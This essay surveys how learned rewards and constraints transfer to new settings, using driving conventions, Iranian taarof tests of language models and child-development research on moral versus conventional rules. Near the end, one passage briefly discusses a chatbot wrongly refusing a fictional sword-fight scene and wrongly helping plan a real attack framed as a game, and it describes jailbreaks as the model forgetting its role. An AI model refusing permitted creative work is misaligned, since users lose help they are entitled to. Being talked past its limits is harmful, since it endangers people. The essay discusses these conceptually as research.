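These results assume that the watcher knows each person's exact probabilities. With a finite number of recordings, satisfying the rank condition may not help much, according to *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024). The paper describes two people who both want to be in the second of two places. In the first person's world, nothing anyone does affects where they end up, while in the second person's world, one act in one place affects this very slightly.

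Both people behave almost at random, and would also do so if they wanted to be in the first place instead. The rank condition holds as long as there is any effect, however slight. But a program that learned the opposite reward would fit the recordings nearly perfectly, then head the wrong way in a world where its actions mattered.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replaced the yes-or-no condition with an angle that measures how differently two settings leave the reward ambiguous. The angle is zero when the rank condition fails. When it is small, halving it roughly quadruples the upper limit on the error in a new setting. In their own windy grid, where the wind blew from a different direction for each of two experts, the learned reward transferred better when the wind was stronger. They also showed that a reward learned from a single expert transfers with limited error to settings where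 the dynamics are nearly the same.

In the newest work, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Villin, Freihaut and colleagues developed a program that estimates which setting would reveal the most about the reward and requests a demonstration there. In a test with 100 random mazes, one version did as well with 20 demonstrations as a program that took the mazes in turn did with 100. It often picked unsolvable mazes. With every goal walled off, the expert wandered evenly over the open squares, which showed that those squares were all worth the same.

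Other recent work deals with cases where the watcher has less choice. Villin and colleagues report that *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides guarantees for transferring a learned reward from one observed setting to one known target, if the recordings cover the situations that will come up there. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) is about choosing a reward that holds up reasonably well when ambiguity remains.

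### The reward of an Ohio driver

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour ask whether a reward learned from one car in one city could train another car in another city. In all their theorems, every expert has the same reward, and only the dynamics or the discount factor differ. The theorems are therefore a good guide for Cleveland and Cincinnati, because the hills are steeper in Cincinnati but drivers in both cities care about the same things.

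That assumption fails for conventions, because a convention is part of the reward and changes with the community. Ohio drivers put a penalty on the left lane, and British drivers put one on the right. Watching an Ohio driver on ice can reveal that she dislikes being in the left lane, not just aiming for it, and even how much. But the penalty measured in Ohio would not carry over to Britain.

Other drivers complicate this, because their movements are part of the dynamics. Suppose an Ohio driver keeps right only to avoid oncoming cars. Then the correct reward penalizes collisions but not driving in the left lane. A program with that reward would switch sides in Britain once it had a model of how British cars move. Observing Ohio drivers as traffic changes can test this explanation. If they used the left lane freely whenever it was empty, oncoming cars would account for the whole habit.

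Oncoming traffic does not explain why the driver sat behind a tractor for two minutes beside an empty lane. Something else kept her to the right, such as the law, respect for rules or a fear of what might come around the bend. To the extent that it was the law or custom, her reason was specific to Ohio. Many conventions, such as not wearing pajamas to school, can be broken without any physical danger like oncoming traffic.

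An empty road in Kent is physically much like an empty road in Ohio, so a reward learned on one should transfer almost perfectly to the other by any measure that depends only on the dynamics. The program would then keep right in Kent, where people drive on the left. It would still score well on the Ohio driver's reward, which is all the theorems guarantee.

A watcher with recordings from both roads could at least tell that no single reward explains them, because one reward can produce only one pattern of behavior under the same dynamics, and the recordings would contain two. Cao and colleagues allow for this in their theorem, which states that a reward that fits both people either is unique up to a constant or does not exist. Rolland and colleagues suggest that the watcher could also follow one person while the environment changes, provided that the reward stays fixed. A Swedish driver in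 1967 would not have met that condition, because the driver's reward changed when the country switched sides of the road.

Some researchers have begun to relax the assumption. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) combine recordings of people who have different rewards in the same environment. They assume that the rewards have low rank, meaning each is a mixture of a few shared components, such as a dislike of collisions or a dislike of the left lane. A program can then learn about one person's reward partly from recordings of others, but it still needs some information about that person to estimate their mixture. A program trained only on recordings of Ohioans may estimate the components well and still have no basis for estimating how much of each is in a British driver's reward.

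### Putting the country into the state

An engineer might reply that the reward doesn't have to change if the country is one of its inputs. Each state would then include both the lane and the country. A driver who prefers the right lane in Ohio and the left lane in Britain would have a single fixed reward, and the theorems would apply again.

Another theorem at first seems to show that nobody can learn how a rule depends on the country. Rolland and colleagues proved that if the state includes an exogenous variable, no number of experts is enough to recover the reward, even up to a constant. A variable is exogenous if its next value depends only on its present value, and not on anyone's acts or on the rest of the state. In the road example, the country is exogenous because nothing a driver does changes which country she is in.

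The theorem proves much less than that, because its proof constructs an alternative reward that differs from the true one only by a bonus that depends on the exogenous variable. In the windy grid, for example, the bonus could be five points for every moment of north wind. The traveler can't affect the wind and gets these points whatever they do, so the bonus doesn't change their behavior. This is why the program could not recover the reward but still planned perfectly for new mixtures of winds.

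The ambiguity is even simpler when the country doesn't change during the drive. Suppose *v* is 50 in every British state and 0 in every Ohio state, with γ at 0.9. In Britain, the terms in *v* then add 50 − 0.9 × 50, or five points per moment, in either lane. A person deciding whether to move to Britain would care about those five points, but they don't affect which side of the road anyone should use.

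The watcher cannot learn the British rule because nobody in the recordings drove in Britain. With two lanes, two countries and two acts, the reward consists of eight numbers, one for each combination. The Ohio recordings bear on only the four for the United States. The "everywhere" rule and the "local" rule from the previous section give different values for the four for Britain, and both fit every recording.

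The theorems on recovering the full reward rule out states that are never visited. Cao and colleagues assume that every state appears repeatedly in the recordings, and remark that it is clearly impossible to learn the reward of a state that no one can reach. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour require every person to spend some minimum share of the time in every state. Villin and colleagues have no such requirement, and their upper limit on the error in a new setting has two parts. The first shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The second comes from whatever none of the available settings could reveal about the reward, and more demonstrations in those settings do not reduce it.

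The wind was different because the recordings included every wind direction, and only the proportions were new. If the recordings had included only days with a north wind, the traveler's preferences in a south wind would have been as unknown as the rules of the road in Britain.

### Choosing the features in advance

Restricting the form of the reward can resolve gaps of this kind. A program can learn weights for a short list of features instead of a separate number for every state and act. Rolland and colleagues give an example from economics, in which a firm decides how much to invest while its productivity varies for outside reasons. Because productivity is exogenous in this way, the program cannot recover the reward in its general form. But if the engineer specifies that the reward is a weighted sum of the firm's sales, remaining capital and new investment, the program recovers the weights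 exactly.

An engineer might represent the driving rule with the feature "is on the right-hand side" or the feature "is on the side the law requires." A program with the first feature would keep right in Britain, and a program with the second would keep left. The two features have the same value in every Ohio recording, so the recordings cannot determine how a program with both should divide the weight between them. If the engineer supplies only one feature, the engineer has decided whether the rule is local before the program processes any recordings.

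The second feature creates another problem if the engineer uses it for every rule. A program that learned in Ohio to "avoid whatever the law forbids" would treat the rule against hitting pedestrians as a local regulation too. To choose the right feature for each rule, the engineer must already know which rules depend on the law.

### Learning limits instead of rewards

Moral rules may be more like limits than preferences. Most people don't weigh a pedestrian's life against a few minutes of their time. The third kind of learner, which looks for acts that people avoid whatever the reward, might therefore seem better suited to finding moral rules. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods of this kind.

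Kim, Swamy and colleagues present a widely used method for learning constraints from expert demonstrations in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. Their example is a kitchen robot that should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. The program starts with no constraints and works out how to do each task as well as possible. It then marks as forbidden any state that it visits and the experts don't, plans again with the new constraints, and repeats the process. Using many tasks helps because an expert who makes only sandwiches may have no reason to visit much of the kitchen, and the program could wrongly mark those areas as forbidden.

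The method assumes that all the tasks share the constraint, just as the earlier one assumed that all the experts shared the reward. If the cook in one kitchen always wore a hat and never broke a plate, the program would learn both rules in the same way, and finding a rule across all the tasks in that kitchen would not show that it holds in every kitchen.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether an engineer could avoid this extra machinery by building the constraints into the reward as penalties. This often works within one setting, but it can fail when the constraint changes, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) show with a small example in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In a driving version of that example, a driver prefers going fast to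 going slow by 2 points. Without a rule, she would go fast 88% of the time, but a rule allows at most 75%, so she goes fast exactly 75% of the time.

A program that doesn't account for the rule will estimate that she prefers fast by only 1.1 points, the preference that would produce 75% without the rule. If someone then abolishes the rule, the program will still predict 75%, when the right answer is 88%. A program that accounts for the rule can establish only that the preference is at least 1.1 points. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also proved that a learned reward will work for every possible level of the constraints, and for all nearby dynamics, only if it matches the true reward up to a constant.

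Penalties and constraints also carry over differently to new environments. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a learned penalty may fail to prevent an act in a new environment if other rewards there outweigh it, whereas a learned constraint still rules the act out. This is a good reason to prefer constraints for the rule against hitting pedestrians, but penalties for the rule about lanes. In Britain, a program with a modest penalty on the left lane would still move left to escape an oncoming truck, while a program with a constraint against that lane could not. Choosing the safer treatment therefore requires already knowing which kind of rule the program has learned.

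### What a learned constraint contains

Researchers test learned constraints in new environments. *ILCL* (2025), for instance, describes a test of constraints learned in three tasks in 18 new, randomly generated environments. Such tests can show whether a program has learned a rule or only memorized a route. But a constraint may fail to transfer for a physical reason even when the rule stays the same.

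*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) describes an expert driving through a forest without hitting any trees. The true constraint is the trees' locations. But the driver also avoids every position and heading from which a crash has become inevitable, such as a few feet from a trunk at full speed. Anyone who enters this larger region hits a tree, so avoiding the trees and avoiding the whole region produce the same behavior. The paper proves that, under idealized conditions, the constraint-learning method learns the larger region.

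In simulations with a round obstacle and about 200 demonstrations, that region was bigger for a car that turned and changed speed sluggishly than for a nimble one. A constraint learned from the nimble car works for the sluggish one because it covers little more than the obstacle, and the program can calculate the sluggish car's stopping distance when it plans. A constraint learned from the sluggish car makes the nimble one overcautious because it includes a wide margin that the nimble car doesn't need.

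Qadri and colleagues suggest removing the effects of the car by collecting demonstrations under many different dynamics, learning a constraint from each set and keeping only what every constraint forbids. This should work well on Ohio's roads. A loaded truck needs a longer gap in front of it than a sports car does, so the extra distance would drop out. The places that drivers avoid in every vehicle and on every surface would remain, including the tree, the spot where a pedestrian is standing and the left lane.

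## What goes wrong when a learned rule is moved to a new place

A program that has learned in Ohio to avoid both pedestrians and the left side of the road can make two mistakes in Britain. It can wrongly keep a rule, by driving on the right among drivers who keep left. It can also see British drivers keeping left and circling roundabouts clockwise, conclude that the rules it learned in Ohio no longer apply, and wrongly stop braking for pedestrians, though that rule protects people just as much in Britain.

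When travelers wrongly keep a rule, it is usually a convention, because conventions are the rules that change at the border. Wrongly dropping a rule does the most damage when the rule prohibits harm, and a new place can easily seem to permit that harm. In a city where cars edge through crowds and drivers don't stop at the crosswalks, a watcher might conclude that hitting people is acceptable there.

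### When to keep a rule

A program that can't tell which kind of rule it has learned can still weigh the two mistakes against each other. Let p be the probability that the rule holds in the new place, C_keep the cost of keeping it wrongly and C_drop the cost of dropping it wrongly. Keeping the rule costs nothing if it holds and C_keep if it doesn't, so the expected cost of keeping it is (1 − p) × C_keep. The expected cost of dropping it is p × C_drop. Keeping the rule is therefore better when

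(1 − p) × C_keep < p × C_drop

Adding p × C_keep to both sides and dividing by C_keep + C_drop gives

p > C_keep / (C_keep + C_drop)

The table applies this to three rules from Ohio. The harm values are invented. An awkward moment or a few lost seconds counts as one unit, and a death counts as a million.

| Rule | C_keep | C_drop | Keep the rule if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greet people by shaking hands | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
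| Don't hit pedestrians | 1 | 1,000,000 | about 1 in a million |
| Keep right | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1/2 |

Offering a handshake where people bow is a little awkward. Ignoring someone's outstretched hand where people shake hands is a snub, and I have counted the snub as twice as bad.

A traveler should offer a hand if there is at least a one-in-three chance that people there shake hands, and a wrong guess won't matter much.

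Braking unnecessarily for a pedestrian delays a driver by only a few seconds. A driver in a new city should therefore keep the rule against hitting pedestrians unless the chance that it holds there is below about one in a million. Seeing other people drive aggressively, however often, could not justify that much confidence that the rule doesn't hold.

Wrongly keeping the rule about which side of the road to use and wrongly dropping it both end in a head-on collision, so the driver should choose the side that is more likely to be correct. Keeping a rule when in doubt is safe for the rule about pedestrians, but it can kill people when the rule is about the side of the road. Suppose an engineer has the program keep every rule until it is 95% sure that the rule no longer holds. In Britain, the program is 90% sure that people keep left, so it stays on the right. Its expected loss is 900,000, compared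 with 100,000 if it had moved to the left.

We can use the same numbers to work out when it is worth checking whether a rule holds in the new place. Knowing for certain would save the driver the expected loss from the better guess. That loss is at most two thirds of a unit for the handshake and at most one unit for pedestrians, because a doubtful driver can always brake, but it can reach 500,000 units for the side of the road. Someone who lands at Heathrow therefore has a strong reason to ask which side the British drive on, and almost no reason to investigate whether the rule against hitting pedestrians still applies.

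The program cannot get p or the costs from the Ohio recordings. If it gives every rule from Ohio the same p, it will keep the pedestrian rule at almost any value. But the car will drive on the wrong side in Britain if p is above 1/2, and on the wrong side in Indiana if p is below 1/2. The driver lost five seconds braking for a pedestrian, which shows only that she thinks hitting someone is at least as bad as losing five seconds. If the program took those five seconds as its estimate, it would set C_drop equal to C_keep, and the threshold for the pedestrian rule would rise from one in a million to 1/2.

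### Simulated cars that change sides

In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained one program to imitate human drivers in Boston and another to imitate drivers in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. Each learned from 3,200 nine-second scenes. They then tested both programs in simulations of each city. The Boston program reached its goal in 56% of scenes in Boston but only 42% in Singapore. The Singapore program reached its goal in 55% of scenes in Singapore and 37% in Boston.

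Some failures were clear cases of keeping a convention where it didn't apply. In one Boston scene, a car running the Singapore program drifted left into the oncoming lane and hit another car head-on after 3.6 seconds.

But the side of the road explained little of the overall loss. When Singapore was mirrored so that traffic drove on the right, the Boston program's success rate rose only from 42.3% to 44.0%. Most of its failures in Singapore involved leaving the road or running out of time, partly because the lanes were narrower. Under 4% of scenes involved a collision.

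This test probably understates the danger, because the same program drove all the moving cars. Two cars that both keep right can pass each other safely, even in Singapore, but on a real street there, the program's cars would have met drivers who keep left.

Wang and colleagues then let the Boston program practice on a map of Singapore against copies of itself. It earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. After this practice, versions of the program succeeded in 87% to 94% of scenes, although they had no recordings of Singapore drivers. Extra practice on Boston streets helped much less. The reward did not specify a side of the road, but the map included the direction of traffic. This supports the earlier point that a program penalized for collisions, but not for driving on the left, can switch sides once it has information about how local traffic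 moves.

In another simulation, the programs had nothing to relearn. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) trained driving programs entirely by practice, without human recordings. A program that had practiced only on maps of American cities scored 0.747 in Singapore on a measure of how closely its driving resembled people's, and one whose training maps included Singapore scored 0.748. The programs also did well there on a safety test in which the other cars replayed recorded human drives and so kept left.

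Wu and colleagues' description of this left-hand driving as emerging "without explicit supervision" is generous, because their maps store the legal direction of every lane and the reward penalizes driving against it. In effect, the engineers chose the feature "is on the side the law requires" over "is on the right-hand side." Wu and colleagues attribute the left-hand driving to the way they varied the cars' handling and rewards during training. Whichever explanation is right, the program needs a detailed map that already contains the local convention.

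Without such a map, an engineer might try mirroring the recordings. In *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering*, Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues (2025) flipped American road images left to right and trained a small program to predict steering angles from them. On Australian highways, it did even worse than a program trained on the original images, with a mean squared error of 930. Further training on 30,000 Australian images reduced the error to 3.5, the lowest of the four versions they tried. The researchers blame the high error on mirrored road signs and other features that flipping distorts. However, the program also tended to steer in the opposite direction from the human driver, as it would if someone had flipped the images but not the steering angles. This makes the high error hard to interpret, though the benefit of local data is clearer.

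Pooling recordings from many places creates a different problem. The recordings will show drivers turning right on red in San Francisco but not on similar streets in New York. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Drive Anywhere*, call the task "ill-posed" unless the program knows where each recording comes from. When they added a label for the region, a single program could handle both left-hand and right-hand traffic. This puts the country into the state, as discussed earlier, and still requires data from each country.

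### Automated driving on real roads

When the British company Wayve first tested its driving system on roads in the United States, with no American training data, the system performed poorly. According to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*, training on 100 hours of American data made it five times better, and another 400 hours made it 40 times better than at the start, about level with its performance in Britain. The system had to learn to drive on the right and to handle four-way stops, right turns on red and merging from short on-ramps. *Wayve's latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving* (James, 2025) also lists road signs and unprotected left turns.

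With no German data, the system did three times better in Germany than it had in its first American tests. By then it had learned from both British and American roads. Some of the improvement may have come from Germans driving on the right, as Americans do, and some from the more varied training. The company reported these figures itself and gave only ratios, not the underlying failure rates, so nobody can tell how often the car went to the wrong side or how much of the relearning concerned conventions.

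Wayve later drove one version of the system in 90 cities across three continents without adjusting it for any region. According to Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025), the company had no data from 14% of those cities. But its fleets had collected data in London, Tokyo, Stuttgart and the San Francisco Bay Area, so the system had already learned from driving on both sides of the road. In a new city, it had to recognize which of two familiar conventions applied, which is much easier than discovering one it had never seen. Wayve (2026) has since reported driving in more than 500 cities in one year on the same basis.

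Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) reports that Uber and Wayve opened London's first self-driving taxi service in September 2026, with a person in the driver's seat ready to take over. London is Wayve's home city, so the service does not test whether learned driving rules transfer to a new place. Waymo's move in the other direction, from America to Singapore, will be more informative. The trade magazine that carried James's report announced, also in September, that Waymo was preparing to launch there.

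These driving results all concern wrongly keeping a rule. In both self-play studies, the engineers penalized collisions in every city and let the map determine the side of the road, so they had sorted the two rules themselves before training began. Wayve's system learned from human drivers, who try not to hit pedestrians in any of these countries, so nothing in its data indicated that this rule was local.

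### Iranian manners

Mistakes about manners usually do little harm, but they are common and easy to test. In Iran, people practice *taarof*, a system of ritual politeness in which they often make offers they expect others to refuse. At the end of a ride, a taxi driver may say "Be my guest this time," and the passenger should insist on paying. An American who says thank you and gets out without paying has wrongly applied a convention from home.

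Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, tested language models on such situations with TaarofBench, a set of 450 role-play scenarios. Each scenario gives the setting, the roles of two people and the first person's remark, and the model has to reply as the second person. In 70% of the scenarios, Iranian manners call for taarof. In the rest they call for directness, as when an employee offers the CEO a traditional tea that it would seem disrespectful to refuse. Another model, GPT-4, judged whether each reply met the expectation, and its judgments matched human ones on 94% of a sample of 50.

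The researchers also gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people. One of the three groups was heritage speakers, who have a family background in the language.

| Who replied | Correct when taarof was expected | Correct when directness was expected |
|---|---|---|
| Five language models | 34–42% | 76–93% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Heritage speakers of Persian | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Native speakers of Persian | 81.8% | 90.9% |

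A program that rates politeness classed 84.5% of replies from the language model Llama 3 as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met Iranian expectations. The replies followed a convention of politeness that does not hold in Iran.

Low scores could also mean that the models' training data contained too little about taarof, rather than that the models failed to apply what they had learned. To check how much the language mattered, Gohari Sadr and colleagues translated the scenarios into Persian. DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6% to 68.6% where taarof was expected, and GPT-4o's rose by 33 points. The models had evidently learned more about taarof than their English replies showed.

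Deleting the words "in Iran" from the English scenarios made little difference to how the three larger models behaved, which is strong evidence that they were wrongly keeping a rule learned elsewhere. Even a visitor who doesn't know the local manners might hesitate on learning that the conversation is in Tehran.

Lack of data probably explains some of the remaining gap, since even in Persian DeepSeek V3 stayed 13 points below native speakers. Twelve worked examples raised Llama 3's score on test scenarios from 37.2% to 57.6%. Gohari Sadr and colleagues take this as a sign of hidden knowledge, but the examples covered all twelve topics in the test, so the model may have learned some of the rules from them. Training on pairs of good and bad replies raised Llama 3's score to 79.5%, close to that of native speakers.

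After that training, Llama 3's score also rose where directness was expected, so it had not just learned to refuse everything. But a model that now declines the first offer of coffee in Tehran might do the same in Ohio, and the researchers leave the effect on other cultures' norms to future work. All five models date from 2024, so the scores do not describe current systems. Gohari Sadr and colleagues report that models also struggled outside Western norms on other tests, including NormAd-Eti. Most of those tests use multiple-choice questions, and a model could answer them correctly but still accept a free ride when a taxi driver refuses payment out of politeness.

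### Prohibitions that a new setting seems to lift

One scenario in TaarofBench shows how learning a local convention could lead someone to drop a rule that prevents harm. A guest has declined chocolate several times, and the host says, "I won't take no for an answer." Under Iranian etiquette, the guest should accept the chocolate out of respect, even if they don't intend to eat it. One non-Iranian participant instead replied, "Excuse me? I said no!"

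That participant caused only a little offense by keeping a rule from home. A program that learned from many such scenes that "no" is only the start of a negotiation could do far more harm. If it applied this lesson to a patient who refuses an operation, it would drop a rule that protects people from serious harm. Under the formula, it should respect the refusal even if there is only a small chance that the patient means it.

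The new setting can also be within the same country. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) point out in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that a writing assistant for a fantasy game should be able to discuss violence that would be out of place in a kindergarten. A chatbot may move between settings like these many times a day. If it refuses to write a sword fight for the game, it has wrongly kept a rule, and the user doesn't get the scene. It can also wrongly drop a rule, for example by helping to plan a real attack that a user describes as part of a game.

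Leibo and colleagues describe jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, as cases where the model forgets which role it is meant to play. Users can cause this deliberately because a chatbot often has no evidence about its setting except what they tell it. A self-driving car in Britain, by contrast, can check its location from the signs, lane markings and oncoming traffic.

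## Harm as evidence that a rule is moral

The recordings from Ohio contain hardly any accidents, because nearly everyone brakes. But a watcher who knows what a moving car does to a human body can work out that a driver who didn't brake would break the pedestrian's bones, whatever the Ohio legislature had decided. The watcher therefore has a reason to expect the rule about pedestrians to hold in Britain too, based on knowledge about injuries rather than on the recorded driving.

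If an act is wrong because it hurts someone, and how much it hurts depends only on the act, then it is wrong in every community and under any authority. On this proposal, a learner who can see or predict that breaking a rule hurts people has evidence that the rule is moral.

### The child at the swings

Turiel believed, roughly, that children learn moral rules by thinking about harm they see, and don't need to be told them. In his example, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a nursery-school child who wants a swing pushes off the child using it and hits him. A child who sees this connects the victim's pain with pain she has felt herself, and considers whether the attacker had a good reason. She also imagines the same scene without the attack. Because she prefers the version in which nobody gets hurt, she concludes that people shouldn't hit each other.

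The encyclopedia points out that Turiel doesn't explain how the child knows which reasons are good, or why she prefers that the other child be unhurt. It also notes that "people ought not to hit each other" does not follow from "it would be better if he were unhurt" without a further premise. Even a program that predicted every injury correctly could not derive what people should do unless an engineer added the assumption that hurting people is normally wrong.

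Preschoolers get plenty of evidence about who gets hurt. In *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Pre-School Children*, Nucci and Turiel (1976) gave early results from four of their ten preschools, where they had recorded 48 moral and 50 conventional misdeeds. A child, almost always the victim, responded to 82.5% of the moral misdeeds, often by crying or giving angry orders, and a third of the time by hitting back or doing something similar. Children responded to only four of the conventional misdeeds, and in three of those cases the child was copying an adult.

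The teachers reacted about equally strongly to moral and conventional misdeeds, with average intensity scores of 1.42 and 1.45 respectively. One teacher was furious with a boy who had drawn on something with a crayon. Teachers mostly responded to conventional misdeeds with orders, requests and reminders of the rule, but to moral ones by talking about the victim's injury or feelings.

Suppose an observer knows that children respond to 82.5% of moral misdeeds and 8% of conventional ones. If the observer starts from even odds, seeing a child respond raises the odds that the misdeed was moral to about ten to one. But to find those rates, someone must first sort a sample of misdeeds into moral and conventional. Observation can't do that sorting, because a child who gets hit cries whether the rule against hitting covers every school or only this one.

 

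A child who hits someone has less evidence of the harm than the victim does. *Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions* compares hitting with falling off a couch or touching a hot heater. Those accidents hurt the toddler, who learns to be careful, but hitting hurts somebody else. The article argues that toddlers therefore depend heavily on social signals to learn that hitting is wrong. This counts against Turiel's claim that nobody has to tell them, at least for the 14- to 24-month-olds the article discusses.

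### Acts without a familiar rule

Children have usually heard that hitting is forbidden, so their answers about hitting may only repeat what adults told them. Judith Smetana avoided this problem in 1985 by telling preschoolers about misdeeds with nonsense names. The children could not have heard of a rule against these acts, and were told only their consequences. They tended to judge an act that made another child cry as they would judge hitting, and an act that led to a scolding from the teacher as they would judge breaking a classroom rule.

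Other researchers changed the effects of familiar acts. Zelazo, Helwig and Lau (1996), in *Intention, Act, and Outcome in Behavioral Prediction and Moral Judgment*, asked 72 children aged three to five and 24 undergraduates about situations with unusual causes and effects, such as one where hitting gives people pleasure. *Children's judgments of psychological harm in normal and noncanonical situations* (2001) reports that even three-year-olds take a person's unusual reactions into account when they judge psychological harm. When deciding on punishment, the younger children mostly went by the outcome, while older participants were more likely to consider what the person had intended. Small children therefore consider how an act affects the particular person, rather than just memorizing a list of bad acts.

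Harm does not influence every judgment more than rule-breaking does, however. Rakoczy, Behne and colleagues (2015), in *The Side-Effect Effect in Children Is Robust*, told four- and five-year-olds about Anna, who opens a cage to play with a mouse and so lets out a bunny as well. In one version the bunny frightens a baby. In another it frightens nobody, but Anna is in "Filla Land," where bunnies are not supposed to run around the room. The children were more likely to say that Anna had let the bunny out on purpose when this had a bad result than when it had a good one, and the effect was about the same whether the bad result was a frightened baby or a broken rule.

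### Disgust at the dinner table

Shaun Nichols offered a different explanation for why people treat harmful acts specially. Seeing or imagining someone in pain is upsetting, and perhaps this distress, rather than the harm itself, is why people refuse to let an authority excuse the act. On Nichols's theory, children learn rules of all kinds from the people around them, but treat rules about acts that evoke strong feelings differently from the rest.

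To test this, Nichols needed acts that are upsetting but harmless, and chose disgusting ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his 2002 experiments, in which participants read about Bill, who spits into his glass of water at a dinner party and then drinks it. They then said whether this would be all right if the hosts had announced that anyone could spit in their food or drink. Their answers were closer to the usual answers about hitting than to those about pajamas, but their reasons were about disgust. In a second experiment, people who were less easily disgusted were more likely to accept the hosts' permission.

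If Nichols is right, a watcher who can predict only harm will misclassify rules like the one Bill broke. The watcher would also have to know what upsets people.

Edward Royzman, Robert Leeman and Jonathan Baron doubted that the spitting was harmless. In 2009 they repeated the experiment and asked whether Bill's action had negatively affected anyone. Seventy-one percent of their participants thought it had affected the other guests, and these people were more likely than the others to say that Bill shouldn't spit even with the hosts' permission.

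The three also suspected that reading about Bill had influenced how people then answered Nichols's questionnaire about disgust. When they gave the questionnaire two weeks before the story, it no longer predicted whether people would think the spitting wrong in a country that accepted it, or if there were no norm against it, but how much harm people saw in the act did. Royzman (2011) reports that harm was also the best predictor for another supposedly harmless act, incest between siblings.

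These results favor harm over disgust, but they are correlations. Someone who already feels that Bill did wrong may then look for a victim at the table. Some evidence also supports Nichols. Yucel and colleagues cite experiments in which seven-year-olds judged breaches of unfamiliar rules more severely after hearing emotional testimony about them. They consider it an open question whether feelings produce the distinction between moral and conventional rules or result from it.

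A watcher could get Bill's case right under either theory by counting the guests' revulsion as a harm. The hosts' permission would not make the guests less sick, so it would not excuse Bill. In a country where nobody minded spit, there would be no revulsion. This could explain why Nichols's students thought a breach of etiquette was wrong whatever the authorities said, but not wrong everywhere.

### Comparing what happened with what would have happened

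Visible distress is only a rough sign of harm. Heiphetz (2013) reviews evidence that distress can prompt moral judgments, but that people also make these judgments without it. A man whose accountant secretly steals from him may stay cheerful for years. Tears are also not always a sign of wrongdoing, since preschoolers do not condemn someone for making a child cry if the child's reaction is unreasonable.

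Philosophers often define harm by a comparison instead. An act harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. The amount of harm can be written

harm to person *i* = max(0, *u*ᵢ(without the act) − *u*ᵢ(with the act))

where *u*ᵢ measures how well things go for person *i*. If a pedestrian's welfare is 0 when the driver brakes and −1,000 when she drives on, then driving on does 1,000 units of harm. If the act leaves someone better off, the harm is zero. The child at the swings made the same comparison when she imagined the scene without the attack. The man with the dishonest accountant counts as harmed, although he has noticed nothing.

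The definition has well-known problems. Suppose the driver hits a pedestrian whom a truck would otherwise have hit a second later. He would have been no better off without her act, so the formula gives zero, but few people would say that she did him no harm. A watcher classifying a rule can mostly avoid this problem by averaging over many occasions, because such coincidences are rare. A harder problem is that many harmful acts break no rule. A baker who opens a better shop, for example, may ruin the shop across the street. The watcher can therefore use harm to help classify a rule already found, but can't find the rules by looking for harm alone.

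### Two tables of losses

Driving on the left in Ohio kills people, as does failing to brake for pedestrians. An observer who classed a rule as moral whenever breaking it causes harm would therefore class both keeping right and braking for pedestrians as moral rules, and would wrongly keep right in Britain, where traffic drives on the left.

What separates the two is how the harm depends on everyone else's behavior. Here is what the driver of an oncoming car loses, on average, depending on which side this driver and everyone else use:

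| Loss to the oncoming driver | Everyone else keeps right | Everyone else keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| This driver keeps right | 0 | 1,000 |
| This driver keeps left | 1,000 | 0 |

And here is what a pedestrian in the road loses:

| Loss to the pedestrian | Everyone else brakes | Everyone else drives on |
|---|---|---|
| This driver brakes | 0 | 0 |
| This driver drives on | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The recordings come from the world in the middle column of each table, where someone loses 1,000 when a driver breaks either rule. In the right-hand column, everyone else has adopted the alternative. Keeping left then does no harm and keeping right kills people, but a pedestrian still loses 1,000 when a driver doesn't stop.

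This suggests testing whether the harm would remain if everyone switched to the alternative rule. Call the present rule *R* and the alternative *R′*, and let *L*(*x*, *y*) be the loss to others when one person follows *x* and everyone else follows *y*. The harm of breaking the rule today is *L*(*R′*, *R*) − *L*(*R*, *R*). After the switch, the harm of the same act is *L*(*R′*, *R′*) − *L*(*R*, *R′*). For keeping left, the harm goes from 1,000 to −1,000, so the act then prevents a loss. For hitting pedestrians, it stays at 1,000.

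The watcher should also check that the world where everyone follows *R′* is no worse as a whole than the one where everyone follows *R*, by comparing *L*(*R′*, *R′*) with *L*(*R*, *R*). Suppose each boat on a lake may catch only ten fish a day. If everyone ignored the limit, the lake would soon be empty, and one more boat exceeding it would harm nobody. The watcher would class the limit as a convention from the first comparison alone, even though dropping it ruined the fishing for everyone. The choice of which side of the road to drive on passes this second check, since the loss is 0 whether everyone keeps right or everyone keeps left.

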